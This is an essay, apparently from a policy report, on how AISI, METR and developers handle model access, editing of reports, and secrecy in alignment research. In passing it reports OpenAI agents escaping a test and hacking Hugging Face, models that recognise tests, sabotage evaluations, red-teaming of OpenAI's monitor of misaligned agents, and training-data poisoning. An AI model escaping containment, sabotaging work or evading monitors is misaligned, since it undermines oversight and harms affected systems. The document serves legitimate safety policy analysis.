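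## Access to models and independence from developers

AISI's most distinctive alignment results came from models the public couldn't yet use. Anthropic chose to share those models, and in September 2026 it withheld a new one, apparently at the White House's request. Researchers who need a developer's help also have to worry that the company could be less helpful next time if it dislikes their findings. This pressure affects government employees, academics, private evaluators and developers' own safety teams to very different degrees.

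### What each kind of access makes possible

Anyone can study a released model by sending it messages and counting how often it misbehaves. AISI needed nothing more for its research on sycophancy. Other work needs something that only the developer can provide, unless the developer has released the model for anyone to download:

| Access | What it adds for alignment research | What AISI is known to have had |
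|---|---|---|
| Public use | Measuring how a released model behaves | The same as any customer |
| Pre-release use | Finding a bad tendency while the developer can still delay or retrain the model | Several Anthropic and OpenAI models |
| Safeguards off | Seeing what the model does when no filter steps in | Some models, in its cyber tests |
| Full reasoning | Comparing the model's reasoning with what it tells the user | Claude models, but not GPT-5 |
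| Internal activity | Looking for signs of deception that never appear in the text | Open models only |
| Weights (the numbers that make up the model) | Planting flaws, retraining the model, repeating a test years later | Open models only |
| Training records | Tracing a bad tendency to its cause | None for the top private models |

Pre-release access matters mainly because it lets the developer fix problems that testers find before anyone gets hurt. A problem found a month after release mostly helps the developer improve the next model. Early access makes little difference to research on general questions, such as why models flatter people.

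Switching off safeguards is more complicated in alignment research than in capability testing. Some safeguards are separate filters that block dangerous requests or answers, and testers who remove them can see what the model itself would have done. Others, such as refusing to help with weapons, come from the model's training. A version without that training is ideal for measuring what a model can do. But it is in effect a different model, so its tendencies may not match those of the model customers will use.

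Access to internal activity could help researchers evaluate models that recognise tests. If researchers find the pattern of activity associated with recognising a test, they may be able to suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. With a copy of the weights, they could do this without asking the developer each time. But the weights are the company's most valuable property, and anyone who stole them could run the model without safeguards. The developer could instead run the researchers' experiments on its own computers, but it would then see every experiment.

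Training records are most useful after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, then described what an independent investigation of such an incident would require. According to The Decoder, investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident, and interview staff. They would also need to find out whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months.

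METR now has some of the deepest publicly known access of any outside group. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Keeping the work on the company's machines reduces the risk of a leak, which is a real concern. METR disclosed on its list of updates that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive.

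Less is public about CAISI's access. Its newest agreements cover testing models before and after release, as well as "targeted research", which could include almost anything in the table.

### The White House's request and its reversal

AISI had trouble getting access to models well before the White House became involved. According to Computer Weekly, a committee of MPs raised concerns in 2024 about reports that some developers had not given the institute the pre-release access agreed at Bletchley.

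By the summer of 2026, AI companies no longer decided alone who could use their models. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Earlier that year, the administration had also stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Stan (2026) in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

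In September Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of American organisations, and AISI did not get it. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

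The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

Anthropic seems to have complied. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts the September launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI. OpenAI's actions are less clear. Kelly includes its two new models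 among those AISI would not get to test, but OpenAI declined to comment.

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. According to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by The Straits Times, developers could again give AISI early access without angering the White House. Neither the companies nor Trump's representatives had responded to Reuters by then. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, called the reversal a big win for Britain but expected a fight over the tougher security measures and international regulation that the British government was preparing to seek.

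Only 17 days passed between the two newspaper reports, but by the time of the reversal Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were already public. AISI could no longer warn about them before release, though it could still study them. Mythos 5.1 was a more serious loss for research, because AISI could not study it even as a paying customer while Anthropic limited it to American organisations.

The White House's stated concern was hacking, and it had no obvious objection to alignment research. But a developer can't let researchers study a model's tendencies without also giving them access to its abilities, so AISI's alignment researchers lost access. They might have kept some access if AISI had already arranged to run alignment tests on the developers' own computers.

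METR, a private American nonprofit, published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Opus 5.5 on the day Anthropic launched the model. AISI, which Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, apparently hadn't been able to test it. Doing research inside a government other than the American one doesn't guarantee access to models.

AISI now needs consent from both the company and the United States. The reversal removed an American objection but did not require any company to share its models, and the White House could object again to the next model. CAISI faces less of this risk because its own government is unlikely to block its access, but it has far fewer people to work with the models it receives.

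### Proposals for a legal right of access

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* five weeks after the reversal. A month earlier, it had questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The MPs concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

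The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Three bear directly on AISI's work: the government has no legal power to obtain a model, nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, and developers don't have to produce evidence of safety before release. Another gap concerns companies' internal use of models, where a misaligned model could cause trouble long before any pre-release test. The committee also wanted a power to restrict or halt a model's release.

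The committee did not treat that last power as part of AISI's present job. It said that AISI "is not a regulator" and that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with the government, accountable to Parliament. On this view, AISI supplies evidence for those decisions. But Britain has no obvious body to make them. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (September 2026) found that many regulators deal with some harms from AI and none coordinates the others.

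Outside Parliament, people disagree about whether AISI should become the regulator. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants to give it the authority to set and enforce safety standards for frontier models. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wants AISI to be an independent technical body at arm's length from ministers, and argues that regulatory powers would threaten its status as a trusted adviser.

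The think tank's worry makes sense for alignment research in particular. A law, like a contract, can't specify every detail of access. Parliament could require a developer to provide a model 30 days before release, but the developer might then provide a slow connection, hide the model's reasoning and assign nobody to answer questions. AISI's sabotage research depended on much more than permission to send messages to a model. Companies that expect AISI's findings to lead to a fine would probably have their lawyers check every reply to its researchers.

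Ritchie argues the other side in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, pointing out that AISI can't compel companies to engage with it and can only advise them to reduce any serious risk it finds. The autumn dispute strengthens his argument, because AISI lost access despite three years of goodwill. When access depends on goodwill, a company also decides which models to share, and it has the least reason to share a model whose problems it wants to hide.

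A separate regulator would answer part of the think tank's objection. It could hold the legal power and use it only when a developer had refused AISI, while AISI continued to negotiate deeper access. Developers might still treat AISI as the regulator's informant, especially if the regulator acted on AISI's reports. Even so, requiring a basic test by law and keeping deeper access voluntary seems better than either arrangement alone, because a company would gain little by refusing the test and could still have informal contact with AISI's researchers.

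Such a law would have been of limited help in September. Britain can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there. As the committee notes, American and Chinese companies make most of the leading models, and British law has limited reach over them. If the United States forbade what Britain required, a company would most likely obey the US government and delay its British launch. Britain would therefore need an agreement with the US government as well as its own law.

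The government has moved slowly on this. It once told MPs that it would put AISI on a statutory footing, but the aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary work with developers, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. That would stop well short of compelling developers to cooperate. During the September dispute, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, about regulation, but said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

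Anthropic says that it and other companies signed a White House accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. This could provide some of the independent verification that the committee found missing, but the companies would still pick the evaluators and decide what to show them.

### Who chooses the questions and who pays

Access is one of several ways in which a developer can influence research about its own models. The main arrangements compare roughly as follows:

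| | Who chooses the questions | Who can cut a report | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | AISI, within what developers share | Ministers; developers' rights are unclear | Taxpayers |
| Academics on grants | The academics, within the funder's aims | Usually nobody, if they use public models | Governments, charities and some developers |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, within what Anthropic shares | Anthropic, though METR can disclose that it did | Mostly donors |
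| A developer's safety team | The company | The company | The company |

Academics are the most independent in most respects, but that independence comes with the shallowest access to models. A professor who needs only a public model can publish an embarrassing result without asking anyone, but she can't find out whether the next model has the same flaw until its public release.

AISI can choose its own research questions, but the models that developers provide have affected which ones it can answer. Its second round of published sabotage tests covered four models, all of them Claude. Readers therefore know more about how Claude behaves when asked to do safety research than about how Google's models do, and most of the unfavorable results are about the company that cooperated. This gives other developers a reason to withhold their models. Equal access to every company's models would remove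 that reason, which is an argument for a legal minimum level of access even if every developer is honest.

Anthropic, Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft have all supported the Alignment Project, and AISI tests models from some of these companies. This shared funding is probably less of a threat to AISI's independence than it looks. OpenAI's £5.6 million equals only about 8% of AISI's annual budget, and it goes to outside researchers. If OpenAI withdrew the money over a finding it disliked, some professors would lose their grants, but the people who had tested the model would keep their salaries. The risk is greater for the grant-holders, some of whom may hesitate to criticise a company that could help fund their next project.

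Research agreements, such as the one between AISI and Google DeepMind on monitoring models' written reasoning, create a subtler conflict of interest. If Google DeepMind later relies on that monitoring to argue that a model is safe, AISI may have to judge a method that its own staff helped develop. Those staff would be well qualified to find the method's weaknesses but would have some reason to overlook them. AISI could assign the evaluation to people who hadn't worked on the agreement, although this is hard in a small field where many researchers have worked together.

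The clearest conflict of interest on the public record involves ARIA, which is a partner in the Alignment Project and funds AI safety research of its own. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain ARIA's chair. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to Narayan, the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Chi Onwurah, called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to it, how the government would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by having the person step aside from particular decisions.

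Clifford's case shows that paying outsiders does not guarantee a government's independence from developers, because the person who chooses the outsiders can have ties to a developer too.

Less senior researchers also move between developers, AISI, universities and nonprofits. A tester who hopes to work for Anthropic next year has a reason to be lenient when testing its models, though a record of finding serious flaws might impress an employer more. A recruit from a developer may still own shares in it. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from holding equity in the company they evaluate, and a government institute should expect at least as much of its testers. Barring testers from joining a developer for a year after they leave would go further, but it would make hiring harder for AISI, which already struggles to match developers' pay.

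### Who can cut a report before publication

METR's reports are the best public evidence of how developers edit independent research, because METR discloses the edits. When it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it shared its report with OpenAI before publication. METR's Lucas Sato later listed what was removed: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. He wrote that the removals had not affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he thought the review was reasonable for a public report not intended as formal oversight.

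In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's own report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Anthropic had cut five passages from the report, and METR (2026) checked the reason given for each cut. It found four of the cuts fairly labelled and would have worded the fifth label differently. It also thought that publishing the passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

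The cuts were much heavier in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very unsure about it. Outside experts, who might interpret the evidence differently, cannot see it.

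These reports cover different subjects, so they don't establish a trend. Still, deeper access probably brings heavier editing, since a company has more to lose from what an evaluator learns in its offices than from what any customer can learn. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that repeatable tests matter as well as access. Others often can't repeat an embedded evaluator's work, so the public has to trust the evaluator's findings.

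Byrne raised the cuts with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the Liaison Committee in November. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham replied that he had been speaking directly to the leading companies, and that some people there had become worried and thought intervention was needed.

METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic despite the heavy cuts. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A developer that wanted only praise could have chosen a different evaluator, and still could next time. METR is well placed to take that risk, having raised about $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026.

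Much less is public about what developers can remove from AISI's reports. AISI could copy METR and begin each report by stating whether the developer asked for cuts and whether those cuts affected the conclusions. It can also give ministers evidence that it can't publish, an option METR mostly lacks. The public still wouldn't see that evidence, but somebody outside the company with the power to act would.

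### Developers' own safety teams

Developers' own employees have the best access to models. They can read the training records, inspect the weights and test a fix the same week. They also have the least protection if they come into conflict with the company.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in "OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks" (October 2026) that the company accused them of breaking its rules on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

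Outsiders can't tell who is right because the evidence is confidential, but the dispute matters for external research either way. Evaluators rely on a developer's employees to tell them which results are odd and which questions to ask. If those employees think a careless message to METR or AISI could get them fired, they will say less, and evaluators will learn less than the access agreement was meant to allow. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

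OpenAI continued to give METR access. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, attacked OpenAI's internal system for catching misaligned agents. They found several new weaknesses. METR had published a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. A company can apparently tolerate public criticism of a fixable flaw while being very strict about what its own staff reveal.

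The Commons committee listed weak whistleblower protection as one of the ten gaps it identified. Better protection would also help AISI, because employees who could lawfully report problems to its testers could reveal what the company had left out.

### Have governments published findings that developers disliked?

AISI has published findings unflattering to developers, including Mythos Preview's poor results on the half-finished sabotage tasks and GPT-6 Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* describes an AISI report that found testers could bypass the safeguards of every system they tried.

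None of these is known to have appeared over a developer's objection. Anthropic collaborated on the sabotage tests, so it presumably accepted that bad results might be published. The finding about safeguards applied to every company, which gave no single developer much reason to complain, and it came with praise for how much longer AISI's testers now needed to get past them. According to Computer Weekly, Narayan presented that report as a product of "working directly with developers" to find and fix vulnerabilities. This is a sensible way to make models safer, but an institute that helps developers fix problems quietly rarely tests whether it could publish a finding over their objections.

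CAISI's harshest published results were about agents built on DeepSeek's models. It didn't need the company's cooperation because anyone can download those models, and an American agency had no obvious political reason to avoid criticizing a Chinese company. A government team would show its independence more clearly by publishing a serious finding about a developer that had given it private access and asked it not to publish.

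## Classified and sensitive research

A finding about an AI model may stay private because the developer objects, because a government classifies it, or because researchers hold it back to avoid helping an attacker. Officials tend to call all such findings "sensitive", which makes it hard to judge how much secrecy alignment research needs.

### State secrets, trade secrets and dangerous findings

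A state secret is information that a government has classified because its release could damage national security. Only the government can release it, and leaking it can be a crime. A trade secret, such as the details of how Anthropic trains Claude, belongs to a company, which can share it with anyone it trusts. A dangerous finding could help people do harm, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards. A researcher can come across one without seeing anything confidential, and she usually decides whether to publish it.

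A single document can contain several kinds of information that are withheld for different reasons. Before releasing its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), on preventing the misuse of its models for weapons, Anthropic removed proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and some unfinished analysis.

Most of the secrecy that alignment researchers encounter protects trade secrets. It kept METR from publishing much of its best evidence on how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it keeps AISI from tracing a model's bad tendency to the training that produced it. Dangerous findings come up less often, mainly in research on how an agent could get past the systems that monitor it. State secrets hardly come up, and none of AISI's published work on sabotage, sycophancy or debate appears to have depended on them.

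Alignment researchers also have their own reason to keep some material private. If they publish every scenario from a sabotage test, a developer may collect the text along with other web data and train its next model on it, and that model may then recognise the test. This justifies withholding some test scenarios, but not the method or the results.

Officials sometimes withhold information that isn't secret in any of these ways. President Trump's order of June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. The ability level at which the scheme applies is also classified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order did not classify the rules for how developers and the government work together, but the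 White House kept them private anyway. An official told Axios that just because something is unclassified, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

The White House planned to show the rules of its AI framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Researchers and allied governments couldn't tell how the scheme would work, or whether any foreign government would get early access to models. Nolan (2026) reported critics' warning that the government might be quietly deciding which companies get a head start. A benchmark loses its value if developers can train their models to pass it, but that doesn't justify hiding the rules on confidentiality and access.

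### Clearances, secure sites and the "born secret" rule

To work on classified research, a scientist usually needs a security clearance, which involves a background check, and a reason to see the particular information. She has to do the work at an approved site, on computers that aren't connected to the internet, and she can't take her notes home.

These rules are especially awkward for AI research because outside researchers normally reach frontier models over the internet. A developer has to install a copy in the secure environment before anyone can test it there, so the newest model may not be available there for some time. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that Anthropic and the US nuclear security agency had spent over a year looking for ways to use Claude safely in top-secret environments.

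Vetting often takes months. If it takes six months and a researcher stays for two years, she can't do the classified part of her job for a quarter of her time. She could also miss a generation of models while she waits. Only people who already have clearances could use the 30 days' early access under Trump's order.

People with clearances generally also have to submit writing about their work for official review before publishing it, often even after they leave the job. In spring 2026, AISI released its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times. A month-long review would have made the findings much less useful to people defending their networks.

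American law on nuclear weapons is stricter still. As Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone creates it, whereas most other information is public until an official classifies it. The rule applies to a student using a public library as well as to a government scientist. The government can prosecute people who share the information with reason to believe it will be used to injure the United States, and can ask a court to stop them beforehand.

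In 1979, the US government sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article by Howard Morland that used public sources and interviews to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. The government argued that the danger lay in bringing certain ideas together for the first time, and a judge temporarily blocked publication. Officials dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the case.

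Zhang and Henderson think that an AI model's explanation of how to build a bomb might well violate the same law, even if the model had learned only from public sources. Developers can filter a private model's answers, but nobody can do this reliably for a model that anyone can download, so the weights of a downloadable model might themselves count as secret.

This legal argument rests partly on a ruling that doesn't bind other courts, but it shows how alignment researchers could encounter state secrets by accident. Many of them depend on open models, and they could lose access to one because of the physics information it could produce, even if they were only studying why it gave deceptive answers. Zhang and Henderson want the government to clarify when the law applies, because private conversations with officials may work only for a few large developers. They also doubt that restricting information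 is still the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct secrets.

### Detecting dangerous questions about nuclear weapons

The best-documented project to combine secret knowledge with a developer's model is between Anthropic and the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but a company can't safely judge how close an answer comes to a secret it isn't allowed to know. An NNSA official told Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated" for such tests (*Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024).

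Anthropic describes how the work proceeded after it began in April 2024:

1. For a year, NNSA staff tested Claude models in a secure environment, trying to draw out dangerous information.
2. They used what they learned to write a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. They wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed them to give it to Anthropic's team.
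3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email.
4. Anthropic wrote artificial test prompts based on examples from the NNSA and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the results, and Anthropic made corrections and repeated the process.

The testing, the list and the final check required cleared staff. Anthropic's staff did the rest, including all the software. The NNSA didn't have to reveal its secrets, and because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations. Anthropic says working across these restrictions was harder than any of the technical work. The tool was ready in August 2025, about 16 months after the partnership began.

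In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and raised no false alarms on the harmless ones. It was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures also reveal what the test contained. If *p* is the share of prompts that were dangerous, then:

0.948*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.962

This gives a *p* of about 0.73. Anthropic used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. In a test of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been dangerous and 80 harmless.

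Real conversations differ greatly from this test set. A perfect score on 80 harmless prompts is statistically compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 4%, and even a 1% rate would matter. If people had 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear subjects and ten dangerous ones, a classifier with a 1% false alarm rate would raise 1,000 false alarms and catch nine or ten real threats.

The classifier raised some false alarms once Anthropic began using it on part of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is encouraging, but Anthropic hasn't published error rates for real traffic.

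Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, is more sceptical. In *Anthropic Has a Plan* (Gault, 2025), she called Anthropic's promise "security theater", since a model that wasn't trained on nuclear secrets has none to reveal. Morland's article is a partial answer to this, because he had no secret documents either. Outsiders can see how well the filter performs, but the NNSA's test results aren't public, so they can't tell whether Claude could do anything similar or how much Anthropic needed the filter.

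A project like this also depends on politics. In February 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, thought the order could affect the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). If the agency stopped working with Anthropic, the company could keep running a classifier it had already built, but it would struggle to find another partner able to check an updated one. Its plan to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is therefore also valuable to the government.

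### What alignment research would need to classify

The NNSA's project addressed misuse, in which a person asks a model for help with a weapon. A perfectly obedient model would have been the most dangerous kind, because it would help anyone who asked. Researchers who study whether a model deceives its own users seldom need to know anything about weapons.

Some alignment research could need classification, depending on where people use AI. If an AI agent sorts classified intelligence reports, researchers checking whether it misleads analysts will have to read those reports. An intelligence agency might learn that another country had planted a hidden behaviour in a widely used model, and publishing the details could expose the source. A government would also want to hide weaknesses in the systems that monitor its own AI agents.

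In all of these cases a particular system or source is secret, but the general method can be public. In October 2025 AISI published work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that attackers could tamper with training data more easily than people had thought. Researchers could use that work to look for tampering in classified systems.

A government also gains less from hiding a good alignment method than from hiding a weapon design. It would normally want every developer to use the method, including foreign ones, because an AI system that escapes its developer's control could do harm in any country. The main counterargument is that reliable control would make a hostile government's AI more useful to it. Somebody could also use research on how models deceive people to build a deceptive model. These are reasons to be careful with individual results, but keeping a method secret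 prevents other developers from adopting it.

### What secrecy cost in cryptography

Cryptography, the science of codes, has a long history of secret government research alongside open academic work. For most of that history, two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. In 1970 James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ wrote two papers on how they might do without one. GCHQ later published them, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis’s papers on public key cryptography*.

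By 1973 Ellis and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson had secretly developed the main methods of public-key cryptography, in which anyone can use a published key to encode a message but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. It now protects much of what people do online.

GCHQ kept the work secret, and in December 1977 it was still only considering possible uses. By then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, unaware of the British work, had published the idea in the United States, according to the US government history *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*. GCHQ disclosed its discovery in December 1997. Ellis had died a few days earlier, according to *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998).

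The secrecy delayed public knowledge of the idea by only about three years, because outsiders found it too, but nobody could have counted on that in advance. GCHQ gained little from the secrecy, and it stayed silent for about two decades after the idea became public, when the main thing left to hide was who had thought of it first. If a government found a reliable way to detect deception in AI, a three-year delay could span many generations of models.

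The second case concerns trust. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical objects used to create digital signatures. Each curve depended on a number called a seed. Anyone could run the seed through a scrambling function and confirm that it led to the published curve. But the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining where they came from, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

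The scrambling made it hard to design a weak curve directly, but an agency that knew of a weakness nobody else had found could have kept trying seeds until one gave a weak curve. The suspicion had some basis. Cook (2026) points out in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that the NSA did put a backdoor into a different standard, for generating random numbers.

Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who reportedly made the seeds, remembered using a joke about himself and a colleague. He died in 2023 and searches for the original records had failed, so nobody could settle the matter by asking. In October 2026, Anthropic's team used Claude to show that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator started from the time on a computer's clock.

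Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote his own program and got the same seeds. He also worked out how much freedom the NSA could have had. Even if it had picked any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first 16 suitable curves each time, it would have had about a billion options:

63 million seconds × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2³⁰

The best-known theory of how the NSA could have cheated relied on about 2⁷⁰ options, a trillion times as many. But the generator produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as NIST published, and nobody knows why the others were left out.

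Most specialists had trusted the curves anyway. But Valsorda thinks years of speculation damaged public confidence in sound security, and Anthropic's team cleared up the speculation as the world was preparing to replace these methods. A sentence of explanation in 2000 could have prevented most of this without any obvious harm to national security.

The NSA now has a similar problem with AI, because its director decides which models fall under the classified testing scheme. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that the agency's deputy director did not name the participating companies in August 2026. A columnist at Semafor argued that governments don't test medicines or cars in secret, and that secrecy won't persuade anyone that officials can judge AI models well. He suspected, though, that the government had little worth hiding yet.

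Secrecy is most dangerous for an alignment institute when it finds nothing wrong with a model. If AISI announces that a model showed no sign of deception but keeps the tests secret, people who distrust the government or the developer have no way to check, so the finding may not reassure them even if it is correct.

### Keeping part of the research open

Governments and researchers have several ways to protect a secret without hiding everything around it:

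| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An open team and a closed team | All of the open team's work | The open team has to trust what the closed team gives it |
| Outside reviewers with clearances | The reviewers' overall judgement | Few people qualify, and each one is another possible leak |
| Delayed release | Everything, eventually | The results may be out of date, and officials can keep extending the delay |
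| Published summaries | The main conclusions | Nobody outside can check them |

Separate open and cleared teams suit alignment research best, because so little of it is secret. The open team could develop a test for deception on public models and publish it, and a few cleared colleagues could then run the same test on an agent in a classified system. The NNSA and Anthropic worked in roughly this way, except that the classified work came first. The cleared staff also need to tell the open team when a method fails, even if they can't say exactly where, or the open team will keep improving the wrong thing.

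Outside reviewers are more useful when the test itself has to be secret. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to check the NSA's standards, with cleared officials still making the final decision. The centres it names already have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, so using them would limit the extra cost and delay. The Federation also wants NIST to publish the criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that get early access to models.

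Adding reviewers creates risks. Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps* summarises a study by RUSI, a British defence think tank, that found no standard way to revoke evaluators' access to models, so some may keep it long after they need it. RUSI considered permission to change a model's internals especially dangerous, because an intruder could alter the model's behaviour without anyone noticing. Reviewers who only read transcripts and results don't need that permission.

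Delaying publication is a good way to handle a weakness that somebody can fix. Researchers tell the developer, agree on a date and publish then. When no system in use is at risk, there may be no need to wait. In July 2026 Anthropic published two new attacks on encryption methods in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, explaining that neither affected any system in use. A bad tendency in a model may take longer to fix than a software bug, so the date should be set at the start. Without an end date, a delay can last as long as GCHQ's, which went on for 24 years.

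AISI uses a mixture of these methods. It has published its misalignment tests, much of its testing software, and even research on attacks. In February 2026 it described an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended models. That October it published a study of whether AI coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited information, which matters because withholding a tool achieves little if an agent can recreate it.

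The AI Security Institute (AISI) leaves out details of its more dangerous results. When its red team let New York Times journalists watch it extract dangerous biological information from a chatbot, the newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. AISI reports its wider testing partly through summaries. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of trends in tests it had been running since November 2023.

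Other findings go only to certain officials and companies. AISI says its briefings are mainly for the rest of the British government, the US government and national security partners, and that it also works with other countries' institutes. Developers get the details of weaknesses in their own models. Restricting the details of a working attack makes sense until the developer has fixed the weakness.

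Secrecy makes much less sense for a study of how often a model lies or sabotages its work, unless the study contains a developer's trade secrets or tests that AISI wants to reuse. Each year, AISI could publish the number of alignment studies it keeps private, with the reason for each and a date for reconsidering it. This would let Parliament see whether the private share was growing without revealing anything useful to an attacker.
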